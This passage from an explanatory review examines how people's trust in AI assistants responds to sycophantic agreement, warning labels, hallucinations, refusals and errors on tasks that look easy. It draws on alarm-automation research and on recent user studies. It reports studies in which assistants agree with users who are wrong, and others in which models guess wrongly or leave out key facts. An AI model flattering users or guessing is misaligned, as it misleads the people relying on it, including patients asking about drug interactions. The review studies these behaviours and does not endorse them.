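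| Conlon and Schwardmann | A version much like the default | Not during the conversation | Slightly less useful |
| Bo and colleagues | A corrective version | Partly, from their program's scores | No detectable change in rated reliability |
| Carro | Ordinary ChatGPT | Half of them could | Less trust, mainly among those who saw the answers |

Each experiment left out a third version of the assistant, and this explains much of the apparent conflict between their results. Trust seems to rise as an assistant goes from opposing users to broadly supporting them, then level off at about the amount of agreement that ordinary assistants already show. Beyond that, more agreement mostly gives users more chances to notice it. No single experiment has covered the whole range, so this curve is a guess from studies that used different tasks and scales.

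Whether a question has a right answer matters less than whether the user learns that answer and blames the assistant for an error. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot's effect on people's choices didn't differ significantly between tasks with correct answers and tasks that depended on taste or values.

### Warning people about agreement

If noticing sycophancy lowers trust, a warning might protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. A banner above the conversation didn't mention sycophancy, warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement could harm relationships and well-being.

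The table gives the effect of each warning as d, compared with no banner at all.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

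A banner that only labeled the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings lowered trust but didn't reliably make people less sure they had been in the right or more willing to make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic assistant without reducing its influence.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. The warnings lowered performance trust by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.08 or 0.09, though only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered. Across the two warnings, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of that size in only one of four cases, the effect of the stronger warning on willingness to repair. The warnings clearly had little effect, including on trust.

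Other evidence suggests that an assistant can influence people who don't trust it. The 15 people in Carro's experiment who called the sycophantic chatbot unreliable had still followed it on every question. One possible reason is that users don't have to change anything when an assistant agrees with them. A patient who distrusts an assistant can refuse its advice to stop a drug, but if it only confirms the patient's plan, distrusting it doesn't change the plan. With the warnings, people also felt just as understood and cared for, and validation may affect them through these feelings.

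### Why the older studies could hardly test agreement

The operator's opinion does not affect a pressure alarm. When the alarm and the operator agree, it is usually because both have detected the same change in pressure, so their agreement is a good reason for the operator to trust the alarm. Older decision aids could also agree with their users, but a typical aid calculated the same answer whoever was using it.

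To study sycophantic agreement, researchers needed a machine that could take in a person's view on almost any subject and argue plausibly for it, and few could have built one before language models. The features that Hancock and colleagues grouped under performance in 2011 describe how a machine handles its task, and none depends on what the user already believes. If agreement did raise trust in the experiments they reviewed, its effect would have been hard to distinguish from that of accuracy.

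Flattery was easier to study than agreement, because a simple program can give everyone the same compliment. Sun and Wang cite earlier research in which people responded to praise from a computer much as they would to praise from a person. Older findings may therefore apply to how users react to compliments, though not to compliments from an assistant that has also just agreed with them.

To separate agreement from accuracy, researchers now need questions that users get wrong. When a user has answered a yes-or-no question correctly, an accurate assistant and a sycophantic one give the same reply, and the user has good reason to trust both. The two assistants differ only when the user is mistaken, and the accurate one then looks wrong to the user.

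## Hallucinations compared with misses and false alarms

A pressure alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Several experiments with older automation compared how these errors change people's behaviour, and false alarms often had the more harmful effect. An assistant can err by giving a wrong answer or by declining a question it could have answered correctly. The older findings would apply if hallucinations affected users as false alarms affect operators. But operators can usually see that an alarm was false, while a hallucination looks much like any other answer.

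### Hits, misses and two kinds of dependence

Researchers use signal detection theory to describe how well people and machines detect events. In the case of an alarm, the theory distinguishes four outcomes. The alarm can sound during a hazard (a hit), stay silent during one (a miss), sound when there is no hazard (a false alarm), or stay silent when there is none (a correct rejection).

Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms, and only a better detector reduces both. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone or something separates hazards from normal conditions, whatever the threshold:

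d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who reports 90% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe trials has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. (It is unrelated to the d that measures differences between groups.)

People can also depend on an alarm in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act while it is silent. Reliance usually covers anything a user does with a system's output, so "narrow reliance" is a clearer name for this second tendency.

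Suppose two systems each monitor 200 trials, 40 of which contain a hazard. One raises 20 false alarms and the other misses 20 hazards.

| | System with false alarms | System with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 20 |
| Misses | 0 | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 140 | 160 |
| How often an alarm is right | 40 / 60 = 67% | 20 / 20 = 100% |
| How often silence is right | 140 / 140 = 100% | 160 / 180 = 89% |
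| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

An ideal operator would double-check the first system's alarms but ignore the gauge while that system was silent. With the second system, they would act on every alarm immediately but glance at the gauge between alarms. They could not choose the right strategy for each system if they knew only that both were 90% accurate.

Twenty false alarms reduce the share of alarms that are correct by 33 percentage points, while 20 misses reduce the share of silences that are correct by only 11, because silences are much more common. When hazards are rare, false alarms should therefore reduce compliance more than misses reduce narrow reliance, even among operators who have no special dislike of false alarms.

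### Which error changes behaviour more

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) removed this imbalance by having failures occur on half the trials. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge and pressing a key if it left its safe range. The gauge was hard to read, so a spoken alert could save them a lot of effort.

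After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds. One group had no alerts and another had a perfect aid. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both flawed aids were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student's response was correct.

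| Aid | How often an alarm was right | How often silence was right | Time to respond when a real failure set off the alarm | Students' d′ for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |

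Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect one, so misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they went along with 35% of its false alarms, whereas students with the miss-prone aid went along with only 5% of its misses.

Students who had the aid with false alarms were also worse at detecting failures than students who had no aid. For someone who makes misses and false alarms equally often, a d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 94% accuracy and a d′ of 2.04 to about 85%.

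The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until an alert. But even when the aid was silent and nothing had failed, they controlled the joystick worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance and narrow reliance, while misses reduced only narrow reliance.

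An earlier drone simulation by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had similar results. The study compared aids that were 60% reliable, and it tracked pilots' eye movements. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

Another possible explanation is that the students expected an alert and looked at the gauge early to be ready for it. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation, but note that early looks should have made decisions faster, and these students' decisions were slower.

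They also suggest that false alarms are easier to notice. An operator can recognize a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until the trial ends, if at all. People who keep noticing errors may conclude that the aid is bad in general, whether or not it sounds an alarm.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had only about eight students. Dixon and colleagues also measured behaviour rather than trust ratings, although their conclusion mentions trust. Other results are mixed. In a mine-detection task, an aid's false-alarm rate made no difference to how much people said they trusted it.

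### Errors that look easy to avoid

How foolish an error looks may matter as much as its type. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, another study of imperfect alarms, notes that people's dependence on automation varies with how obvious its errors are, and cites Madhavan and colleagues (2006). In two experiments, Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an imperfect aid. For some people the aid made mistakes on easy trials, and for others it made them only on difficult trials.

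People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult ones, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, which counts against the idea that false alarms are always more harmful. The researchers recommended telling operators about an aid's specific limitations so that they could better judge when it was likely to be more accurate than they were.

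When an automated aid makes an easy error, such as missing a target in plain view, users can reasonably infer that it will struggle with harder versions of the same task. The inference is weaker for a language-model assistant because it does many unrelated tasks. A patient who sees an assistant miscount the letters in a word learns something about its ability to count but little about its knowledge of pharmacology.

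Errors on easy tasks are also the ones that users can detect. A patient may lose trust when an assistant miscounts the letters in a word but not when it misses a drug interaction, which is a far more dangerous error.

Visible failures seem to change trust more than visible successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid for identifying and managing faults before it failed, and found that failures affected trust more than correct recommendations did. Similarly, when Jones and colleagues gave people feedback on GPT-5's answers, errors made people less willing to follow the model, but correct answers barely increased their willingness.

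Ordinary learning could explain some of this asymmetry, as in the earlier illustration. One noticed error would lower that user's expectation from 80% (8 right answers out of 10) to 73% (8 out of 11), and it would take four right answers in a row to return to 80%:

(8 + 4) / (11 + 4) = 80%

If people also overreact to failures, recovery would take longer.

### What counts as an alarm when the machine writes

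For most questions, the nearest equivalent of an alarm is an answer, and that of silence is a refusal such as "I don't know". The system has to detect whether it can answer correctly.

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It answers | Right answer (like a hit) | Wrong answer (like a false alarm) |
| It declines | Needless refusal (like a miss) | Justified refusal (like a correct rejection) |

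Compliance would then mean accepting an answer. Narrow reliance would mean taking a refusal as a sign that the assistant can't answer reliably and looking elsewhere instead of pressing it to guess.

Part of this comparison works well. A developer can adjust the confidence a model needs before it answers, much as a designer can adjust an alarm's threshold. A model that answers more readily will give more wrong answers but fewer needless refusals. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the model's knowledge or its estimates of which answers are correct.

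Hallucinations correspond to false alarms and needless refusals to misses, but hallucinations are harder to notice than refusals, whereas in earlier automation false alarms were easier to notice than misses. Users often overlook a hallucination but see a refusal at once, even if they don't know whether it was needless.

If false alarms reduce trust more than misses because people notice them, the older findings imply that refusals will often reduce trust in an assistant more than hallucinations do. Matching each error to its counterpart in the table would give the opposite prediction. If false alarms reduce trust more for another reason, such as interrupting people during a second task, the findings may not apply to conversations with an assistant at all.

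Questions about hazards fit the alarm model differently. When the patient asks whether a painkiller is safe with an antidepressant, a warning in the answer acts as the alarm, and an answer without one acts as silence. Compliance means not combining the drugs after a warning. Narrow reliance means combining them because the answer mentioned no problem.

On this reading, an omitted interaction is a miss and an invented one is a false alarm. When Lee, Simon and colleagues tested GPT-5, all four faulty answers they found were omissions, so they were closer to misses. Newer models still leave things out. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts.

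The two readings can classify the same sentence differently. Suppose an assistant lacks information about a drug interaction and tells a patient that the drugs are safe together. This is like a false alarm if the assistant should have declined to answer, but like a miss if the patient was relying on it for warnings. Researchers applying the older results must therefore specify which decision they mean.

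Neither reading supports the idea that patients will become more watchful after an assistant misses a hazard. The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they knew it would miss some, had a gauge to read, and saw after every trial whether they had been right. A patient who reads a reassuring answer may have none of these advantages.

### How often models guess

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and gets the other 30 wrong whenever it tries them. If it always answers, 30% of its answers are wrong. If it declines 20 of those 30, it gives 80 answers, of which 10 are wrong, so its error rate falls to 12.5% even though it knows no more than before.

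Current models differ greatly in how readily they decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, measures this with what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The rate covers only the questions that a model did not get fully right. Astra answered 59% of these wrongly, and declined or gave a partly correct answer to the rest. The figure therefore does not mean that most of Astra's answers were wrong, and "guessing rate" is a less misleading name.

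To find out how often a model's answers are wrong, we also need to know how many questions it gets right. If k is the share it gets right and g is its guessing rate, then, ignoring partial answers,

share of answers that are wrong = g × (1 − k) / (k + g × (1 − k))

The table applies this formula to invented models that are each asked 100 questions. Two of the rows use the guessing rates of Astra and Argon, but their numbers of right answers are made up.

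| Right answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Refusals | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| 70 | 59% (as for Astra) | 18 | 12 | 20% |
| 70 | 33% | 10 | 20 | 12.5% |
| 70 | 4% (as for Argon) | 1 | 29 | 2% |
| 10 | 8% | 7 | 83 | 42% |

The last row shows why a low guessing rate can mislead. A model that knows very little can decline almost every question and still be wrong in many of the answers it gives. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest guessing rate in the firm's results, at 8%.

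A model can also be highly accurate and still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If it equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Its guessing rate would then be 12 / 21 ≈ 57%, close to Astra's, but only about 13% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

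Companies also use "hallucination rate" for different measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between OpenAI's figures and the 51% probably reflects different questions and a different denominator. The 51% predates version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis's test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so it can't be used to show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

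These figures don't measure what users see. If a user of the model in the table that always answers notices a fifth of its 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, they see 6 failures. A user of the model with a 4% guessing rate sees 29 refusals. If people count refusals as failures, the second model appears to fail about five times as often as the first, even though 2% of its answers are wrong, compared with 30% of the first model's.

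People might not count refusals that way. A refusal can make an assistant seem honest, and a user who has been badly misled before may welcome one. However, Kim and colleagues found that opening some answers with "I'm not sure, but" made people less willing to use an assistant, and a refusal gives the user even less information than a hedged answer.

### What users say about the hallucinations they noticed

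*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, published in December 2025, reports on a largely open-ended questionnaire about ChatGPT in which people described hallucinations from their everyday use. In the winter of 2024–25, 192 people answered it, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had experienced a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

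Of the respondents, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. The paper concludes that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the situation and don't cause a general loss of trust.

These percentages may understate how people react to an error they notice, because they appear to include people who had never noticed one. If all the losses of trust came from the 68% who had definitely experienced a hallucination, 75% of that group (51 / 68) would have lost some trust. The true share is probably lower, since at least two people seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure.

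Those two reactions have no close parallel in the alarm experiments. These people had learned that a kind of error exists and that they might have missed it, and this changed how they saw their past answers even though nobody had shown them that a particular one was wrong. Learning about hallucinations may therefore lower trust among people who have never caught one, though it doesn't help them identify which answers were wrong.

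The survey also can't show that people's trust became better calibrated, because it didn't measure how accurate ChatGPT was for them. One participant trusted its information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. The stakes don't change ChatGPT's accuracy, but they should affect whether someone uses its answer, so this participant seems to be describing their willingness to use an answer rather than how likely they think it is to be right.

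Among participants who had experienced a hallucination, 58% said they recognized it by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. Another 5% relied on intuition or common sense. A well-written answer with one false detail would often pass both tests, and one participant who had noticed no hallucinations accepted that some might have affected them anyway.

Lower trust did not always mean less use. One participant had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before, while another had gone back to ordinary web searches for information. Some participants said that they always verified what ChatGPT told them, but also that they accepted its summaries uncritically. Summaries are hard to check because users would have to read the original to see what was left out.

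The survey asked people only once, so it can't show whether trust recovers after a hallucination. The feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of wrong answers, but the model always produced an argument for an answer, so they don't show how people would react to a refusal.

Researchers could compare the two errors by giving people one of two assistants that can correctly answer the same 70% of questions. On the other 30%, one assistant would always answer and the other would usually decline. Half of each assistant's users would see the correct answers. If visibility determines which error reduces trust more, people without this feedback should have more trust in the assistant that always answers, and people with it should have more trust in the one that declines. A final run of questions that both assistants answer correctly would show how quickly trust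 recovers from each kind of failure.

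## Whether trust carries over from one task to another

A pressure alarm does one task, so an operator can plan around a single reliability figure and the mix of misses and false alarms behind it. Older experiments usually set a single figure like this, and the pooled effects describe how trust responds when it changes. A language-model assistant has no single figure, because it is better at some tasks than others and each user brings a different mix of tasks.

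Take the earlier example of an assistant that is right about 95% of drug interactions and 75% of doses. A user's own rate of right answers is

sum over tasks of (share of their questions) × (accuracy on that task)

A patient who asks nine questions about drug interactions for every one about doses gets right answers 93% of the time, while a nurse who asks them in the opposite proportion gets right answers 77% of the time. Even if each knew their own average exactly, neither would know which answers to double-check or what to expect from questions on a new topic. They have to decide how much to infer from a success or failure on one task about performance on another.

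### One faulty gauge among several

Researchers studied a version of this problem before language models, using machines with several automated parts. Someone with component-specific trust judges each part on its own record, while someone with system-wide trust treats the parts as a unit, so a fault in one part changes their trust in the others.

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall impression of reliability rather than judge each separately, as the theory of system-wide trust predicts.

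With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes later experiments with four and eight gauges, in which one unreliable aid still affected how people treated the others. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than misses did.

Rice and colleagues also tested the effect with imagined failures. They asked 94 people to picture a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people trusted the masks less, and they also had less trust in other devices on the plane, including the autopilot, the landing gear and the video screens. A second study, with 120 people and a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light, had similar results.

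People can reasonably trust one part of a system less after another part fails. An airline that neglects its oxygen masks may also neglect its landing gear, so a passenger who finds a faulty mask has some reason to trust both less. In the gauge experiments, however, the researchers set each aid's reliability separately, so a fault in one was not evidence about the others.

Trust in one part of a system doesn't always spread to the others, though. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one subsystem began to fail, trust in it could change without affecting trust in the other two. Those experiments lasted several days, while most of the studies that found system-wide trust were short and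 often gave people a second task. People may need time and attention to judge each subsystem separately.

Lopez and colleagues gave 82 students a simulated smart home that could adjust the lights in four rooms. Half the students had one voice assistant for all the rooms, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials, but for the next 48 its reliability in the living room fell to 60%. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

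| Assistants | Room | Trust before the fault | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 |
| One voice | Other three rooms, on average | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | Living room (faulty) | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices | Other three rooms, on average | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only for the faulty room. With one voice, it fell for the faulty room and rose for the other three. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because trust changed for all four rooms when one failed, but the rise for the working rooms is the opposite of what happened with the gauges. The working rooms may have seemed better in comparison with the faulty one. The number of voices had no detectable effect on how often students used the automation.

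Most language-model assistants use one name and one style for every task, so they are closer to the single voice. The older research therefore gives some reason to expect that a failure on one task will affect trust in the assistant on other tasks, but it doesn't show whether that trust will rise or fall.

Branding can also lead people to trust similar systems differently. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 116 people who used both ChatGPT and their German university's chatbot, a commercial model customised mainly in its interface. Respondents trusted the university's chatbot more and thought it hallucinated less. Names and logos may not be a good guide to which answers are likely to share the same faults.

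### Predicting the next answer from the last one

Gauges all do much the same job, but a user can ask an assistant about both chemistry and poetry in one conversation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across such different questions. They used the term "human generalization function" for how a person who has seen a model answer one question estimates its chance of answering another correctly.

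They collected 18,972 examples of people applying this rule. In each, a person estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tests on subjects such as law, mathematics and logical puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, which doesn't look like system-wide trust. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked for pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. They trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict these changes, and it achieved an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same set raised this to 0.69. People evidently share ideas about which questions are related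 that go beyond subject headings. The 0.81 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers drew the test pairs from those that an earlier version had rated most and least likely to change beliefs.

Wrong answers influenced people more than right answers did. BERT predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

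These generalisations can fail even when they are reasonable. Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out which position a player held after several swaps in a football match, but got an almost identical problem wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but when asked which of two people had done something clearly wrong, it failed to pick the one who had stabbed someone over the one who had taken away a child's games as a punishment.

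### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how such errors could make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. The better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. They soon see that the first model can only do arithmetic, so they give it those 100 questions and get 100 right answers. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, they assume it can do all mathematics, and give it all 300. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, the second model is worth less when

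200 − 100c < 100, or c > 1

The second model is better for users who lose little from a wrong answer, but worse for users who lose more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues simulated people's beliefs with BERT and compared them with the models' actual answers. Their score gives credit for believing in right answers and doubting wrong ones. If b is the believed chance that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for a question is

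y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

They then divide the total by the highest possible total. A larger α gives wrong answers more weight and represents a user who wants to be surer before using the model.

| Model | Uses the model when over 50% sure | Over 90% | Over 95% | Over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
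| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 scored highest when mistakes mattered little and lowest when they mattered most. But the gap between models when mistakes mattered most is tiny, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could account for it.

Dividing by the highest possible total also removes most of the benefit of making fewer mistakes. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight is on wrong answers. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means the simulated people gave it about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca. If GPT-4 were wrong on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60%, and people relied on answers in proportion to how likely they thought they were to be right, they would rely on a wrong answer from GPT-4 on 12% of questions (0.20 × 0.62) and from Alpaca on 37% (0.60 × 0.61). So the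 results suggest that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to anticipate than a much weaker model's, and perhaps slightly harder, but they don't show that people would be worse off with GPT-4.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives a slightly more pessimistic picture of people's ability to learn an AI's weak points. It reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. This can be consistent with the finding that one answer seldom changes beliefs about an unrelated question, because someone who starts out expecting an AI to be good at everything can trust it too widely without revising any estimate.

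### Judging an assistant by what people find hard

People may also assume that questions they find easy are easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. It makes sense to be impressed when a person solves a hard problem and worried when they fail an easy one, but it makes less sense to judge a machine this way when its errors follow a different pattern.

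They tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%. ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones. As difficulty rose, their predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a randomly chosen human (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). After seeing whether ChatGPT solved one problem, they raised their estimates most if it had solved a hard one and lowered them most if it had failed an easy one.

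That could mislead a patient. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the patient thinks of the assistant as a person equally likely to be an expert or a novice.

| | Right on hard questions | Right on easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 98% |
| Novice | 20% | 70% |

At first, the patient expects it to get 84% of easy questions right. The assistant then explains how fluoxetine slows the breakdown of methadone, which looks hard, and a pharmacist confirms the explanation. The chance that the patient is dealing with an expert rises to

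0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

The patient now expects the assistant to be right on easy questions about 92% of the time (0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70%). They ask it to add up how much paracetamol is in the four cold remedies they have taken today. If the assistant gets only 70% of such sums right, its earlier, genuine success has increased the patient's overestimate from 14 to 22 percentage points.

Projection can also make people too distrustful. If the patient had first seen the assistant get a sum wrong, their estimate of the chance that it was an expert would have fallen to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. They would then expect it to answer only 24% of hard questions correctly, even if the true figure was 80%. The older finding that people lose more trust in an aid when it fails on easy trials could partly reflect the same reasoning.

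Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether people could learn the pattern from experience. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a human or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI succeeded on 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans succeeded on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best plan was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI.

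For some participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in active sentences. Others read about it as a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% of the second group. Human-like design often has little effect on how much people trust an assistant, but this experiment suggests it can affect how widely they apply that trust.

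However, the mistake led to only slightly fewer successes and was hard to spot. Over ten problems of each kind, the best plan would produce 14.4 successes on average, while using the AI for everything would produce 13.2. Someone who tried the human and the AI on 15 easy problems each would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well as the human about three times in ten. Each group also had fewer than 60 people.

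A larger field experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 parents and expectant parents saw answers that were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake seemed. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than a comparison of baby foods. Trust fell 75% more among those who saw the less understandable mistakes, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a less understandable mistake was a poor guide to its general quality.

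ChatGPT-3.5 and the models that Vafa and colleagues tested are long out of date, and people's expectations may have changed with experience. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which used easy and difficult versions of 12 kinds of task, reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. This suggests that people still misjudge AI on tasks that look easy, although overestimating how much an assistant helps is different from overestimating how often it is right.

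### Summaries, code, references and poems

Users trust the same assistant more for some tasks than for others. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted ChatGPT overall and for each of eleven tasks. The table shows five of those tasks.

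| Task | Average trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Solving problems | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Finding references | 2.19 | 0.31 |

Students' overall trust barely predicted whether they trusted ChatGPT to summarise or code. The overall average, about 3.2, was also higher than the average for any single task. This comparison is rough because the two scales had different labels. Still, a general question about trust may not measure the sum of people's judgements about individual tasks.

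Ease of checking doesn't fully explain why students trusted ChatGPT more for some tasks than for others. One student trusted it for debugging because he could tell whether the bug was fixed. But students trusted summaries as much as code, even though a summary is hard to check without reading the original. References are easy to look up, but students trusted them least, probably because so many had turned out not to exist. Being able to check answers helps people find out how good an assistant is, so it lowers trust if the assistant is bad.

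Bouyzourn and Birch note that students' trust in ChatGPT's references had the strongest correlation with their overall trust in it, despite its known problems with references. They suggest that students mistake confident output for accuracy. Another explanation is that students who discover invented references trust ChatGPT less for other tasks. One of the four students they interviewed had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but decided not to trust it for more complex work after finding that its references didn't exist. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, and with only 115 students, the differences between the three highest correlations mean little.

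Ramrath, Scharmann and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Trust in AI Chatbots*, varied the task while keeping the assistant the same. They recruited 602 people and analysed the answers of 594. Each participant watched a video of ChatGPT doing either an objective task (giving directions or explaining a biological term) or a subjective one (suggesting a birthday present or writing a poem in the style of Goethe).

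Participants thought ChatGPT had more expertise in the objective tasks (3.66 against 3.34 out of 5), but they didn't trust it significantly more (3.06 against 2.98). Their intention to use it was practically the same.

This may look like a problem for the perception claim, but the numbers fit it fairly well. The type of task had a correlation of 0.19 with perceived expertise, which had a correlation of 0.44 with trust. If the task affected trust only through perceived expertise, its correlation with trust should be about

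0.19 × 0.44 ≈ 0.08

and that is what the researchers found. A moderate change in perceived ability on one task may simply be too small to change trust very much. Participants also only watched a video, and had nothing to lose if the directions were wrong.

### When the assistant acts

An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so its user also has to judge whether it acts when the user wants it to. For example, an agent might write an accurate, well-written email but send it before the user wanted it sent.

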